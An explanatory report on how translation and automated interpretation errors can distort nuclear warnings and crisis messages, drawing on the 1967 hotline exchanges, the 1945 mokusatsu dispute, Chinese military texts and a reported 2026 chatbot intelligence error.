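# Translation and automated interpretation errors in nuclear command and control

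## How warnings and messages reach the person who decides

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collection of people, sensors, computers, links and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the orders. Early warning is the part that detects and assesses a possible missile attack. A head of state rarely handles the original evidence. People or machines interpret it first, turning a satellite's heat readings into a report that missiles are on their way, or a foreign government's message in Russian or Chinese into a paragraph of English.

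A misinterpretation is a reading of a message, signal or act that differs from what its sender meant or from what caused it. A mistranslation is a misinterpretation that arises when a text is put into another language. A false warning is a report of an attack that is not happening. People made all these errors long before computers could translate, but software now does a growing share of the interpretation. Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software, today using neural networks. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained on text that write, summarise, translate and classify by predicting likely continuations. How much either is used in nuclear decisions is partly secret, and most public information concerns the United States.

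### From a sensor to an order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American system by a former Pentagon space adviser, traces the warning sequence through an imagined first strike during a crisis between NATO and Russia. Infrared satellites are likely to detect the launch first, from the heat of the rocket motors. Software has to separate that heat from a cluttered background. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning programs that apply fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain watch the short routes over the pole and can confirm the track. US practice requires independent kinds of sensor to support a warning, a rule known as dual phenomenology, because a solar reflection that causes a false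 infrared detection should not appear on radar.

Operators then assess the warning. If they cannot dismiss it, officials hold a series of conferences over secure lines. They assess the warning data in the early conferences, hold a missile attack conference if the signs of a launch grow stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in a final conference. These calls connect the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the command centre in the Pentagon and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The calls follow a script so that officers pass on the critical facts quickly and record the decisions.

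The president alone can order a nuclear strike. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes on a card and selects from prepared options. The Pentagon command centre and Strategic Command turn the choice into a short encrypted message and send it to the forces by several routes at once. Crews check that the message is authentic, and two people must act together at critical steps. Bombers can still turn back after that, but land-based missiles cannot be recalled once launched.

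The missile's flight time limits how long all of this can take. Hays puts the warning at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. Detection, assessment and the conference calls all use part of that time, as does transmitting the order if the leader wants missiles to leave before the attack lands. The leader has the rest to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, describes this decision time as "mere minutes" for launch on warning, which means launching in response to a detected attack before its warheads arrive. He adds that leaders may have days or weeks in other crises.

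The pressure on the person who decides depends on policy as well as physics. A state may launch on warning, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards. Hays finds elements of all three in American plans, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear which it would follow. The choice matters a great deal when a warning is false, because a government that waits for a detonation will discover that none comes.

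Some Chinese military researchers expect AI to shorten the time available for a nuclear decision. A New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found deep worry about American AI, according to summaries in Stanciuc's *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (2026) and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the US nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. No one has shown such a capability. Their starting figure also matches the warning time for an intercontinental missile, which suggests that it reflects the missile's flight time more than the time spent deliberating. Even so, Shanahan thinks that the mere perception of a rival handing nuclear decisions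 to machines could be destabilising. Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, raised a similar concern in an August 2026 speech reported in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, warning that adversaries' use of AI may compress decision timelines and raise the risk of escalation.

### From a foreign text to a briefing

A message from another government follows a less fixed route. It may come over a hotline (a direct, permanently staffed link between governments for use in a crisis), through an embassy, in a public speech, or as an intercepted communication meant for someone else. Staff log it and establish who sent it and with what authority. A translator or a program then translates it into the leader's language, and a translator may correct the program's draft. If the text is long or one of many, an analyst summarizes it in a few lines and presents them alongside other intelligence.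 Advisers then discuss what the sender wants, often from the summary, and the leader hears their view with the text or instead of it.

Suppose a note in Chinese says that missile units move to their launch sites. Chinese verbs have no tense, so unless the context settles the meaning, a translator working into English has to choose between "are moving", "will move" and perhaps "would move" if something else happens first. An analyst shortening the note may then write "China is deploying missiles", and an adviser may call that a threat. Each person has acted reasonably, but the leader now has a statement about the present that the sender may not have made.

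Radar can check a satellite warning, but a note from another government has only one source. A second translator can reread the note, and a diplomat can ask the sender what it meant, but both take time, and asking the sender requires that the two governments are still talking.

### Where the meaning can change

Meaning can change between languages, as with the Chinese verb, and also between raw data and the label that a person or program puts on them. An infrared sensor records brightness at a place and time. Calling the source a "missile" adds a label, and calling it an "attack" adds another, since states also test missiles and launch satellites. Agahi (2026) emphasizes this gap in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, arguing that software may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

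Relaying a warning from the person who assesses it to the person who decides is a separate hazard. An operator may think an attack is possible but unlikely, yet the conference call may convey only "possible attack". Choosing which items to send up can have the same effect, because a leader can weigh only the items received. Hays classes automated sorting of information in command centres as a medium risk because it changes how leaders see the situation and may bias their decisions. He classes launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque or unverified models as high risk.

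An episode from 2026 that involved no nuclear forces shows two of these changes in sequence. In September, CNN cited four anonymous sources in reporting that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relayed the account. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it on.

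Commanders treated the report as accurate. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the document more closely, realised that its content came from AI, and called the operation off. The manifest had been mislabelled, and the format then made a chatbot's answer look like any other intelligence. CNN's sources said that comparable mistakes had happened before and that the services had no common standard for catching them.

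The account calls for caution because the Pentagon has not commented and the sources' claim that the report "almost started a war" is a judgement about what China would have done. Nobody has disclosed what the cargo was. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is unclear whether the analyst knew of the misreading before the report went out. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the underlying intelligence was ambiguous or the chatbot produced the nuclear link without any basis.

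### How a model produces a fluent reading

A neural translation program splits a sentence into words or pieces of words and converts each into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. It uses those numbers to build the translation one unit at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every unit in its vocabulary, given the source sentence x and the units already written, so a whole translation y has the probability P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂), and so on to the end. A search procedure finds a sequence with a high score, and the program prints it. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to translations that people have made, and because people mostly write fluent sentences, the output is usually fluent whether or not the source was clear. In the Chinese note, for example, if "are moving" had a probability of 0.48 and "will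 move" had 0.45 (invented figures), the reader would see only "are moving", the same text as if the probabilities had been 0.99 and 0.01.

An LLM produces text of every kind, including translations, summaries and labels, by computing what is likely to come next after a prompt. Further training, much of it on people's ratings of answers, shifts the output towards what users prefer. The probabilities measure which words are likely, not whether a claim is true, so a fluent false statement can score well. Engineers call such output hallucination. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2024) that these models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". To make doubt visible, a designer can display alternative translations or a confidence score, and a user can ask for the ambiguities in a text. But a phrase such as "this is fairly certain" is itself generated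 text, and only testing can show how often it is right. Many LLMs also pick among likely words partly at random, so a second run may give a different reading. Mishra and Reiner observe that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify.

### What is in use and what is planned

Published accounts of AI in NC3 seem to contradict each other, in large part because their writers use "AI" in different senses. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop with 30 specialists, says that AI is already in parts of the American system, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The participants chiefly meant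 "classic" AI, programs that follow written rules, and automation of that sort dates from the air-defence computers of the 1950s. They could not say whether the United States was considering generative AI, the kind that writes text, for NC3.

The software that operators rely on to identify launches is in service, as is Pathfinder, a program at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Mishra and Reiner report that Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data used to sit in separate systems. They also list "analysis and translation" among the support roles that narrow AI tools now fill, but they name no translation system or pair of languages, and "translation" could just as easily mean converting data as translating speech. This is weak evidence that machine translation is used inside NC3,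 and no evidence that it is used on messages between leaders.

Generative AI is much further along in the intelligence work that informs nuclear decisions from outside the command system. By 2024, Fortune reported, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified and commercially available material. The Pentagon has since made such tools available to a far larger group. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general platform, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Those figures cover all kinds of office work and do not show how many prompts involved intelligence. The analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), revisiting their earlier article on AI and nuclear stability, say that the US military used AI to support intelligence analysis and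 planning in its operations in Iran.

Shanahan regards this indirect route as the more immediate danger. An LLM summary can shape an assessment, which can then feed into nuclear planning without any note of where it began. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that Philip Reiner, Mishra's co-author, told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything that informs a leader's decision whether to launch.

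Other uses remain tests or proposals. Hays notes that the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body that develops missile defences, has experimented with algorithms that pick out trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Agahi describes two more projects. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, and in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it "will use" AI to speed up human decision-making while keeping a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. Hays found in January 2026 that the US government had still not explicitly decided to put AI at the points in NC3 where critical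 decisions are made. By June, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was a lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work, though work on NC3 cybersecurity continued.

The best public evidence for China comes from procurement requests. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024, covering command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. These requests show what the army wants, but not what it has received or whether any of it serves nuclear forces.

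The American rules for certifying NC3 equipment are classified, so outsiders cannot check what standard a new program would have to meet. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no agreed US guidance for judging proposals to add AI. They also heard that much of the existing system is too old to run modern AI, which gives some protection until the system is modernised. It is also unclear where the system ends. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and Shanahan points to many more conventional networks that feed or could feed them. A government might keep AI out of everything it labels nuclear and still receive AI interpretations through those networks.

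### The case for AI in warning

One argument for using more automation is that satellites, radars and intelligence agencies collect more data than analysts can read in a crisis. A program that sorts the data quickly could show analysts the important item while there is still time to discuss it. Agahi adds two benefits that relate directly to false warnings. First, software like Northrop Grumman's uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, and a related method compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Second, programs can monitor the sensors for unusual readings that may indicate a broken instrument, and technical failures have caused several of the false warnings on record.

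These are reasonable hopes, and the one about faulty sensors seems the strongest, because engineers can test it on plenty of ordinary data from working equipment. Filtering missile tracks is harder, because a filter can discard a real launch as well as a false one, and comparison with past signatures helps least with a new weapon. There is also no archive of actual nuclear missile attacks to train or test these systems on. The workshop's participants broadly agreed, in general terms, that AI is most useful where the stakes are low, the measures are clear and real data is available, and most risky where the stakes are high and there is little ground truth to check results against.

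Hays argues that AI could give leaders more time, because clearer warning data from well-designed systems would allow longer conferences among more people. Some workshop participants feared instead that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and raise the tempo on both sides. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, would make that worse. The outcome depends on whether officials use the minutes saved to check the warning or to act sooner. Participants also noted that governments can create decision time in other ways, such as changing doctrine, and that nobody had yet compared these with AI. A state that did not plan to launch on warning would gain far more time than any software could provide.

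## The Washington–Moscow hotline in June 1967

Records from the Washington–Moscow hotline give the clearest historical view of how a foreign leader's words reach a president in a crisis. American staff typed notes of when each message arrived, when a translator first put it into English and when the president had it. Those notes are public for the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The Soviet Union had armed Egypt and Syria and wanted Washington to restrain Israel, and Soviet and American warships were operating near each other in the Mediterranean. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts eleven known episodes of hotline use during the Cold War, but the messages are readily available to scholars only for this one.

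### How the link worked

In 1958, Professor Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested to American officials that Washington and Moscow set up a direct link. The idea made little progress until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev had no private line and relied on intermediaries. The two governments signed an agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) said that day that it would help to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". The line opened on 30 August.

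The hotline was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963), each capital had teleprinters, machines that send and print typed text. A cable connected them through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a reserve. American officials had first considered a telephone, but Simon and Simon explain that the planners decided against speech because it invited hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation. The Associated Press's 1985 report *Hot Line* adds that brief impatience in a leader's voice might have sounded like a threat. Print also gave each side time to consult before answering.

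Moscow sent its messages in Russian and Washington sent its messages in English, so each government supplied the other with machines that printed its own alphabet. The memorandum contains no reason for this rule, but the rule has clear advantages. The sender does not have to translate under pressure, and chooses every word in a language that he and his advisers know well. The receiver gets those exact words and can go back to them if the translation seems doubtful. The disadvantage is that the sender cannot check the other side's translation.

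The receiving side therefore did the translation. In *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* (Vergun, 2013), Glenn Nordin, an army officer who worked on the line from 1963 to 1966, said that an American team consisted of an officer translator, an enlisted translator and a teleprinter operator. He thought relying on a translator was risky because "the message can shift with the translator's biases".

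The teams also sent test messages every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. The messages checked the line, which a farmer ploughing a field in Finland once cut, and gave the translators practice. The Pentagon sent the rules of golf, a game the Soviets did not play, and Moscow sent an encyclopaedic account of 17th-century Russian hairstyles. Nordin used passages from a geography schoolbook. By agreement the texts avoided anything political or controversial, so the translators practised on unusual vocabulary but never on a threat or a deliberately vague promise.

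### The message of 8 June

According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, the first substantive message on the hotline came from Premier Alexei Kosygin and reached Washington on 5 June, the first morning of the Six-Day War. The two sides exchanged twenty messages in six days, nine of them from Moscow.

On 8 June Kosygin complained that Israel had seized considerable territory since the United Nations Security Council called for a ceasefire, and he demanded that Israeli troops withdraw behind the armistice line. According to archival notations reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the Soviet terminal sent the message at 9:48 a.m. Washington time and the American terminal received it at 10:15. A translator had produced a sight translation by 10:28, and President Lyndon Johnson had the message at 10:31. A rough translation followed at 10:34, but the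 official translation was not ready until 12:35, about two hours later.

A sight translation is made while reading the original, and is usually spoken. The notations do not define the other terms, but the rough translation was presumably a quick written draft and the official one a checked version. According to the list of messages in The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, Johnson approved his answer on the ceasefire at 11:35. It left at 12:01, 34 minutes before the official translation of the message it answered.

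The 27-minute transmission time was unusual, and the notations do not explain it. The table compares this message with the six others from Kosygin whose notations give all the times up to delivery. It uses the Jewish Virtual Library's text for 8 June and the US State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* for the other days.

| Kosygin's message (Washington time sent) | Minutes in transmission | Minutes to sight translation | Minutes from there to the president | Total to the president | Total to official translation |
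|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June, 6:07 p.m. | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| 7 June, 8:18 a.m. | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 62 |
| 8 June, 9:48 a.m. | 27 | 13 | 3 | 43 | 167 |
| 8 June, 12:20 p.m. | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 55 |
| 10 June, 8:48 a.m. | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 | no time given |
| 10 June, 9:44 a.m. | 8 | 8 | 5 | 21 | no time given |
| 10 June, 11:31 a.m. | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 | no time given |

The short message at 12:20 p.m. on 8 June concerned the USS Liberty, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked that morning off the Egyptian coast. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the scene and told Kosygin over the hotline that Israel had apparently torpedoed the ship in error and that the aircraft were coming only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to President Nasser of Egypt, but he called the vessel a "Liberty Type Ship", as if Liberty were a class of ship and not a name. A State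 Department official pointed out the mistake in a telephone call to the Soviet embassy. It did no harm, because it was clear which ship Johnson meant.

Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, was advising Johnson in the White House during the war. Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1968 record of Thompson's recollections, reports that American operators asked their Moscow counterparts how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin". Johnson's first message, a reply to Kosygin, went out with that greeting. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, who was at the Moscow end, later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them, though Dobrynin himself guessed what had happened. A greeting that was correct in Moscow apparently seemed strange coming from an American president. However, the archived text of the reply,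 Johnson's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), opens with "Dear Mr. Kosygin", so the story rests on Thompson's memory and on what Dobrynin told him.

### The exchange of 10 June

By the morning of Saturday 10 June, Israeli forces were advancing into Syria, Moscow's most valued ally. Kosygin's message arrived at 8:52 a.m. and said that a "very crucial moment" had come. If Israel did not stop within the next few hours, the Soviet Union would act independently, which might lead to a clash with the United States and a "grave catastrophe". It would take the necessary actions, "including military".

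Johnson met his advisers in the Situation Room from 8:57. *Memorandum for the Record*, written by Saunders, gives CIA director Richard Helms's later account of the scene. After someone read out the English translation, Thompson checked the Russian text for the word "military" and found it there. Thompson gave Davis the same account of this check, though both he and Helms were recalling it more than a year later.

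Thompson checked the most important phrase in the message, "including military", against the Russian original. Those words made the message a threat to send Soviet forces into a war in which the United States might face them, whereas without them Kosygin could have meant diplomatic or economic measures. Thompson could check the phrase only because the Russian text had arrived with the English. If the two governments had agreed in 1963 that each would write in the other's language, he would have had only a translation made in Moscow.

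Sources also differ on another verb in the same message. Davis quotes Kosygin as warning of a clash "which will lead to a grave catastrophe", while Simon and Simon quote "which may lead". One of these quotations may have been miscopied from the English, but a president weighing an ultimatum would still want to know which verb the Russian text supported.

Once the advisers were sure of the words, they had to decide what Kosygin intended. Some wondered whether Moscow meant to send forces or was testing American resolve. A very polite answer might look like backing down. Thompson noticed that the Soviet leaders were far more sensitive about Syria than they had been about Egypt, and worried they might suspect Washington of trying to bring down the Syrian government. Helms tried to find out through friendly embassies in Damascus whether the Israelis were advancing as Kosygin claimed.

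At 9:30 Johnson approved a calm, unthreatening reply. He backed it by telling Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to turn the US Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, a signal that needed no translation. McNamara had suggested the move while Johnson was briefly out of the room. Thompson and Helms had agreed, and Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow at once. Helms remembered people speaking in the lowest voices he had ever heard in such a meeting.

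Kosygin sent two more messages that morning. In the first, he said the Israelis were driving towards Damascus. Johnson told him that Israel had accepted a ceasefire, and asked him to confirm that Moscow had used its influence with Syria. Kosygin answered that his government had just been in touch with Damascus. By then the fighting was dying down, and the meeting ended just before noon.

### What software would have changed

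A translation program could have given Johnson a first English version within seconds of a message's arrival. This would have saved up to 13 of the total 43 minutes on 8 June, and up to eight of 17 minutes for the first message of 10 June. The messages averaged only 99 Russian words, and the translators were already quick.

Most of the time went to approving and sending the reply. After receiving the ultimatum, Johnson took 25 minutes to approve a reply, and another nine passed before the American terminal sent it. A translation program would not have shortened either step, though it might have let the discussion begin sooner. Kosygin had spoken of the next few hours, so a difference of eight minutes would hardly have changed the outcome. It would matter much more if a leader received an explanation of a suspected missile launch while the missile was in the air.

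The two governments later agreed on wording in advance to save time in such emergencies. The US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) put the usual translation time at about ten minutes and included a new agreement on short coded messages. Each message was the word ATOM followed by a number, which stood for a full text that both sides already held. ATOM 222, for instance, was a request for urgent clarification because missile warning systems had detected unidentified objects, which could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement covered six situations. Its stated purpose was to cut transmission time, but because the two sides had signed equally authentic English and Russian texts, it also removed the need to translate the opening alarm. The details that followed would still arrive in ordinary English or Russian. Facsimile machines, added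 in 1984, helped with some of these details, since a map can show a stray aircraft's position without any text to translate. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1984) provided for such maps and charts.

Software is a weaker substitute for what Thompson did. A modern program would probably have translated "including military" correctly, and a second program could have pointed to the matching Russian words. But if nobody in the room reads Russian, the advisers cannot judge either program's output, and two programs trained on similar texts may make the same mistake. A later section describes one experiment on how often present-day programs get such phrases wrong. In 1967, Thompson, an experienced diplomat, went back to the original even though a competent person had translated it. The danger with a fluent machine translation is that everyone will accept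 it without checking the original.

Tone is harder still, because readers can agree on every word of a text but disagree about its force. According to the Associated Press, McNamara took Kosygin's first message of the war to mean, in effect, "If you want war, you'll get war." Simon and Simon, reading it half a century later, found no urgency in it, only a general wish to end the fighting and a hint that Washington should press Israel. They also had to allow for Russian habits of directness before calling another of Kosygin's messages curt.

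An LLM can comment on a message's tone as readily as it can translate the message. Given enough background, it might even suggest that Moscow cared more about Syria than about Egypt. But Thompson had dealt with Soviet officials, had lunched with Dobrynin in Moscow three weeks before, and could answer his colleagues' questions about why he read the message as he did. He helped the president consider other explanations of the threat, though it is still uncertain whether his own explanation was correct. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet leaders intended to intervene, and Simon and Simon doubt that the Russian archives will ever settle the question.

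### A channel for warnings or for bargaining

Johnson and Kosygin both thought the hotline had served them well. When they met at Glassboro, New Jersey, two weeks after the war, they mentioned the hotline several times. Johnson thanked Kosygin for starting the exchange and said that through it they had "managed to alleviate the situation". When Johnson proposed annual summits, Kosygin declined, saying the president could always reach him on the hotline.

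Simon and Simon are less impressed with the hotline. They accept that it carried useful information, above all the notice about the Liberty, which Thompson also considered a very successful use of the line and said had made a big impression in Moscow. But they conclude that it was a poor channel for negotiation, because exchanging written messages was cumbersome and Kosygin used the line to deliver an ultimatum as well as to calm things down. They credit the peaceful end of the 10 June exchange mainly to calm judgment in Washington.

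Their best evidence comes from 6 June. Kosygin asked for a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal. Johnson's answer supported a resolution calling for both, but it reached Moscow after the Soviet and American ambassadors to the United Nations had begun talking in New York. Moscow then authorised its ambassador, Nikolai Fedorenko, to accept a ceasefire alone if he could not get the withdrawal as well, and he soon accepted one. Thompson recalled that the advisers in the Situation Room were elated and surprised, because Washington would probably have accepted the withdrawal too. Kosygin then told Johnson of the agreement over the hotline, although Johnson already knew about it.

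Better translation would not have saved that negotiation. Kosygin's evening message took two minutes to translate, but Moscow had taken about ten hours after a decision to get his morning message to the teleprinter, and its instructions to New York lagged behind events. Simon and Simon found a similar delay on 10 June, when a KGB officer in Washington was ordered to sound out an American official over lunch about how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention. By the time they met, the crisis had passed. Leaders with a fast line can exchange threats before they learn through slower channels how the other side is likely to respond.

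The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the leaders judged whether they had avoided a clash and the historians judged how well the line worked for negotiating. A notice such as Johnson's about the Liberty contains a few facts and needs only an acknowledgement, while bargaining needs many exchanges in which each side tests what the other's words allow. The hotline has since added email, chat and video. Simon and Simon think that speech or video would make bargaining quicker, but they warn that it would also bring back the danger of miscommunication that led the planners to choose print. Current proposals for new hotlines face the same difficulty.

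## Two disputed translations: Japan's reply in 1945 and China's nuclear texts

Hotline messages were written for the government that received them, but governments also learn about each other from words meant for someone else, such as an answer at a press conference or a manual for missile crews. Translators of these usually cannot ask the speaker or writer what they meant. Two disputes over such translations recur in writing about nuclear danger. The first is over a word that the Japanese prime minister used in July 1945. The second is ongoing and concerns what can be inferred from Chinese military texts about when China would use nuclear weapons.

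### Suzuki's answer to the Potsdam Declaration

On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration. In the text published by the State Department, they demanded the "unconditional surrender of all the Japanese armed forces" and said the alternative was "prompt and utter destruction". Two days later a reporter in Tokyo asked Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki what he thought of it. His answer included the word *mokusatsu*, written with the characters for "silence" and "killing".

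The Allies learned of the answer by radio. Domei, Japan's semi-official news agency, transmitted it in Latin letters over Radio Tokyo, and American monitors translated it. Their translation appears in the State Department's *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki*. Suzuki called the declaration "nothing but a rehash" of the Cairo Declaration, an Allied statement of 1943, and said that his government found no important value in it. He said Japan had no recourse but to "ignore it entirely", the monitors' translation of *mokusatsu*, and fight resolutely for a successful end to the war.

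*Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations* (Naimushin, 2021) compares the entries for *mokusatsu* in successive editions of Kenkyusha's Japanese–English dictionary. The 1918 and 1931 editions gave "take no notice of, ignore" and "treat with silent contempt". The 1954 edition added "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity", which the 1974 edition dropped. The milder meaning entered the dictionary nine years after the press conference, when people were already arguing about what Suzuki had meant.

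Kazuo Kawai, a lecturer in Far Eastern history at Stanford University, began that argument in 1950. He argued that Suzuki had meant to withhold comment, that the Allies had wrongly taken "ignore" as a rejection, and that a correct translation would have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1968 the technical journal of the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) retold the story for professional linguists. According to the NSA's *Mokusatsu*, the Japanese government had reached no formal decision, so Suzuki gave a politician's usual non-answer. In this account, news agencies reported that Tokyo thought the ultimatum "not worthy of comment", and angry American officials decided within ten days to drop the bomb. The essayist blamed the unknown translator for not noting that the word had two meanings, and blamed Suzuki even more for choosing it.

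The rest of Suzuki's answer is the main difficulty for this account. Even if "withhold comment" replaces "ignore it entirely", he still dismisses the declaration as worthless and promises to fight on. Naimushin remarks that a government asking for more time does not announce that it will fight in the meantime. The Allies had also left no option between accepting and refusing. Domei's English version also used "ignore", so translators on both sides made the same choice. The day before the press conference, Domei had reported that Japan would ignore the ultimatum and fight to the bitter end, and the *New York Times* printed that report on 28 July.

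The best evidence for Kawai's side comes from Saiji Hasegawa, who translated for Domei and attended the press conference. He remembered Suzuki saying "no comment", and once said he should have translated *mokusatsu* that way, but that nobody in Japan then knew the expression. Naimushin takes "the expression" to be *mokusatsu* and infers that the translators had to look it up. Hasegawa more likely meant the English phrase "no comment", since *mokusatsu* had been in the dictionary since 1918 and was in the newspapers that morning. Naimushin's argument does not depend on this inference. He also quotes Chalmers Johnson, a scholar of Japanese politics, who wrote in 1980 that *mokusatsu* does not imply "no comment", "even obliquely".

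American leaders were also reading Japan's diplomatic cables, so they did not have to rely on Suzuki's wording. The historian Richard Frank describes the cables in the National WWII Museum's *Pretty Little Phrases* (2020). Japan was trying to enlist the Soviet Union, then still neutral, as a mediator. Naotake Sato, Japan's ambassador in Moscow, told Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo that the best Japan could hope for was unconditional surrender with the imperial house preserved. Togo replied that this was wholly unacceptable. On 27 July, an analysis attached to the daily summary of intercepts concluded that Japan was nowhere near peace, so officials would have just read that assessment when a gentler translation of Suzuki's answer reached them.

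Bix (2005), in *Japan's Surrender Decision and the Monarchy*, also treats the answer as a rejection, although he criticizes the bombing as militarily unnecessary. In his account, Japan's leaders were protecting the emperor's position and their own, and waiting for help from Moscow. Admiral Mitsumasa Yonai told his secretary on the day of the press conference that there was "no need to rush". Bix also reports that some ministers and advisers later argued that postponing acceptance of the terms had been a mistake. Kawai was therefore right that not everyone in Tokyo regarded the matter as closed, but Suzuki did not tell the public this, and he ignored the ministers' advice.

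The dates also weaken the mistranslation story. The Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* reproduces the order to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August. General Thomas Handy issued it a day before the Potsdam Declaration and three days before Suzuki spoke. President Truman could still have cancelled it, and presumably would have if Japan had surrendered. When he announced the bombing on 6 August, in a statement reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that Japan's leaders had "promptly rejected" the Potsdam ultimatum. Translating Suzuki's reply with a different English verb would almost certainly not have stopped the bomb, because Tokyo would have had to give a different answer.

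The evidence therefore provides much better support for the view that Suzuki refused and that Washington understood him. Yet the mistranslation story persists. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, calls the case widely contested and its effect on American decisions unclear, but gives "no comment" as the word's common diplomatic meaning.

The NSA essayist's advice to translators is sounder than his example. He wrote that if research cannot settle which of two meanings a word has, the translator should report both. He also imagined a colonel who refuses to accept this, shouting at a private that he cannot take a multiple-choice test to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and wants one answer. Translation software that displays only one version gives such an officer a single answer without any dispute over the other meaning.

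### American readings of Chinese military texts

Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has checked American readings of Chinese documents against the originals for some twenty years. In *Lost in Translation* (2006), he examined a sentence that US Air Force intelligence had quoted in 2005. In the Air Force's translation, China "will" monitor foreign progress in the "military use of space while actively developing" antisatellite weapons.

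Kulacki traced the sentence to a journal article by three instructors at a Chinese missile academy. The Air Force translation rendered *ying*, which means "should", as "will", and *junbei kongzhi*, which means "arms control", as "military use of space". It also left out the end of the sentence, which was about being able to decide on a response in good time. The instructors were recommending that China develop the weapons and follow arms control talks so that it would be ready however the talks turned out, but American readers saw a statement of what China had already decided.

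But the correction did not show that China had no such programme. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, so the Air Force's bad translation had supported a conclusion that was largely right. Exposing a mistranslation removes one piece of evidence, but analysts still need other evidence to determine what the other state is doing.

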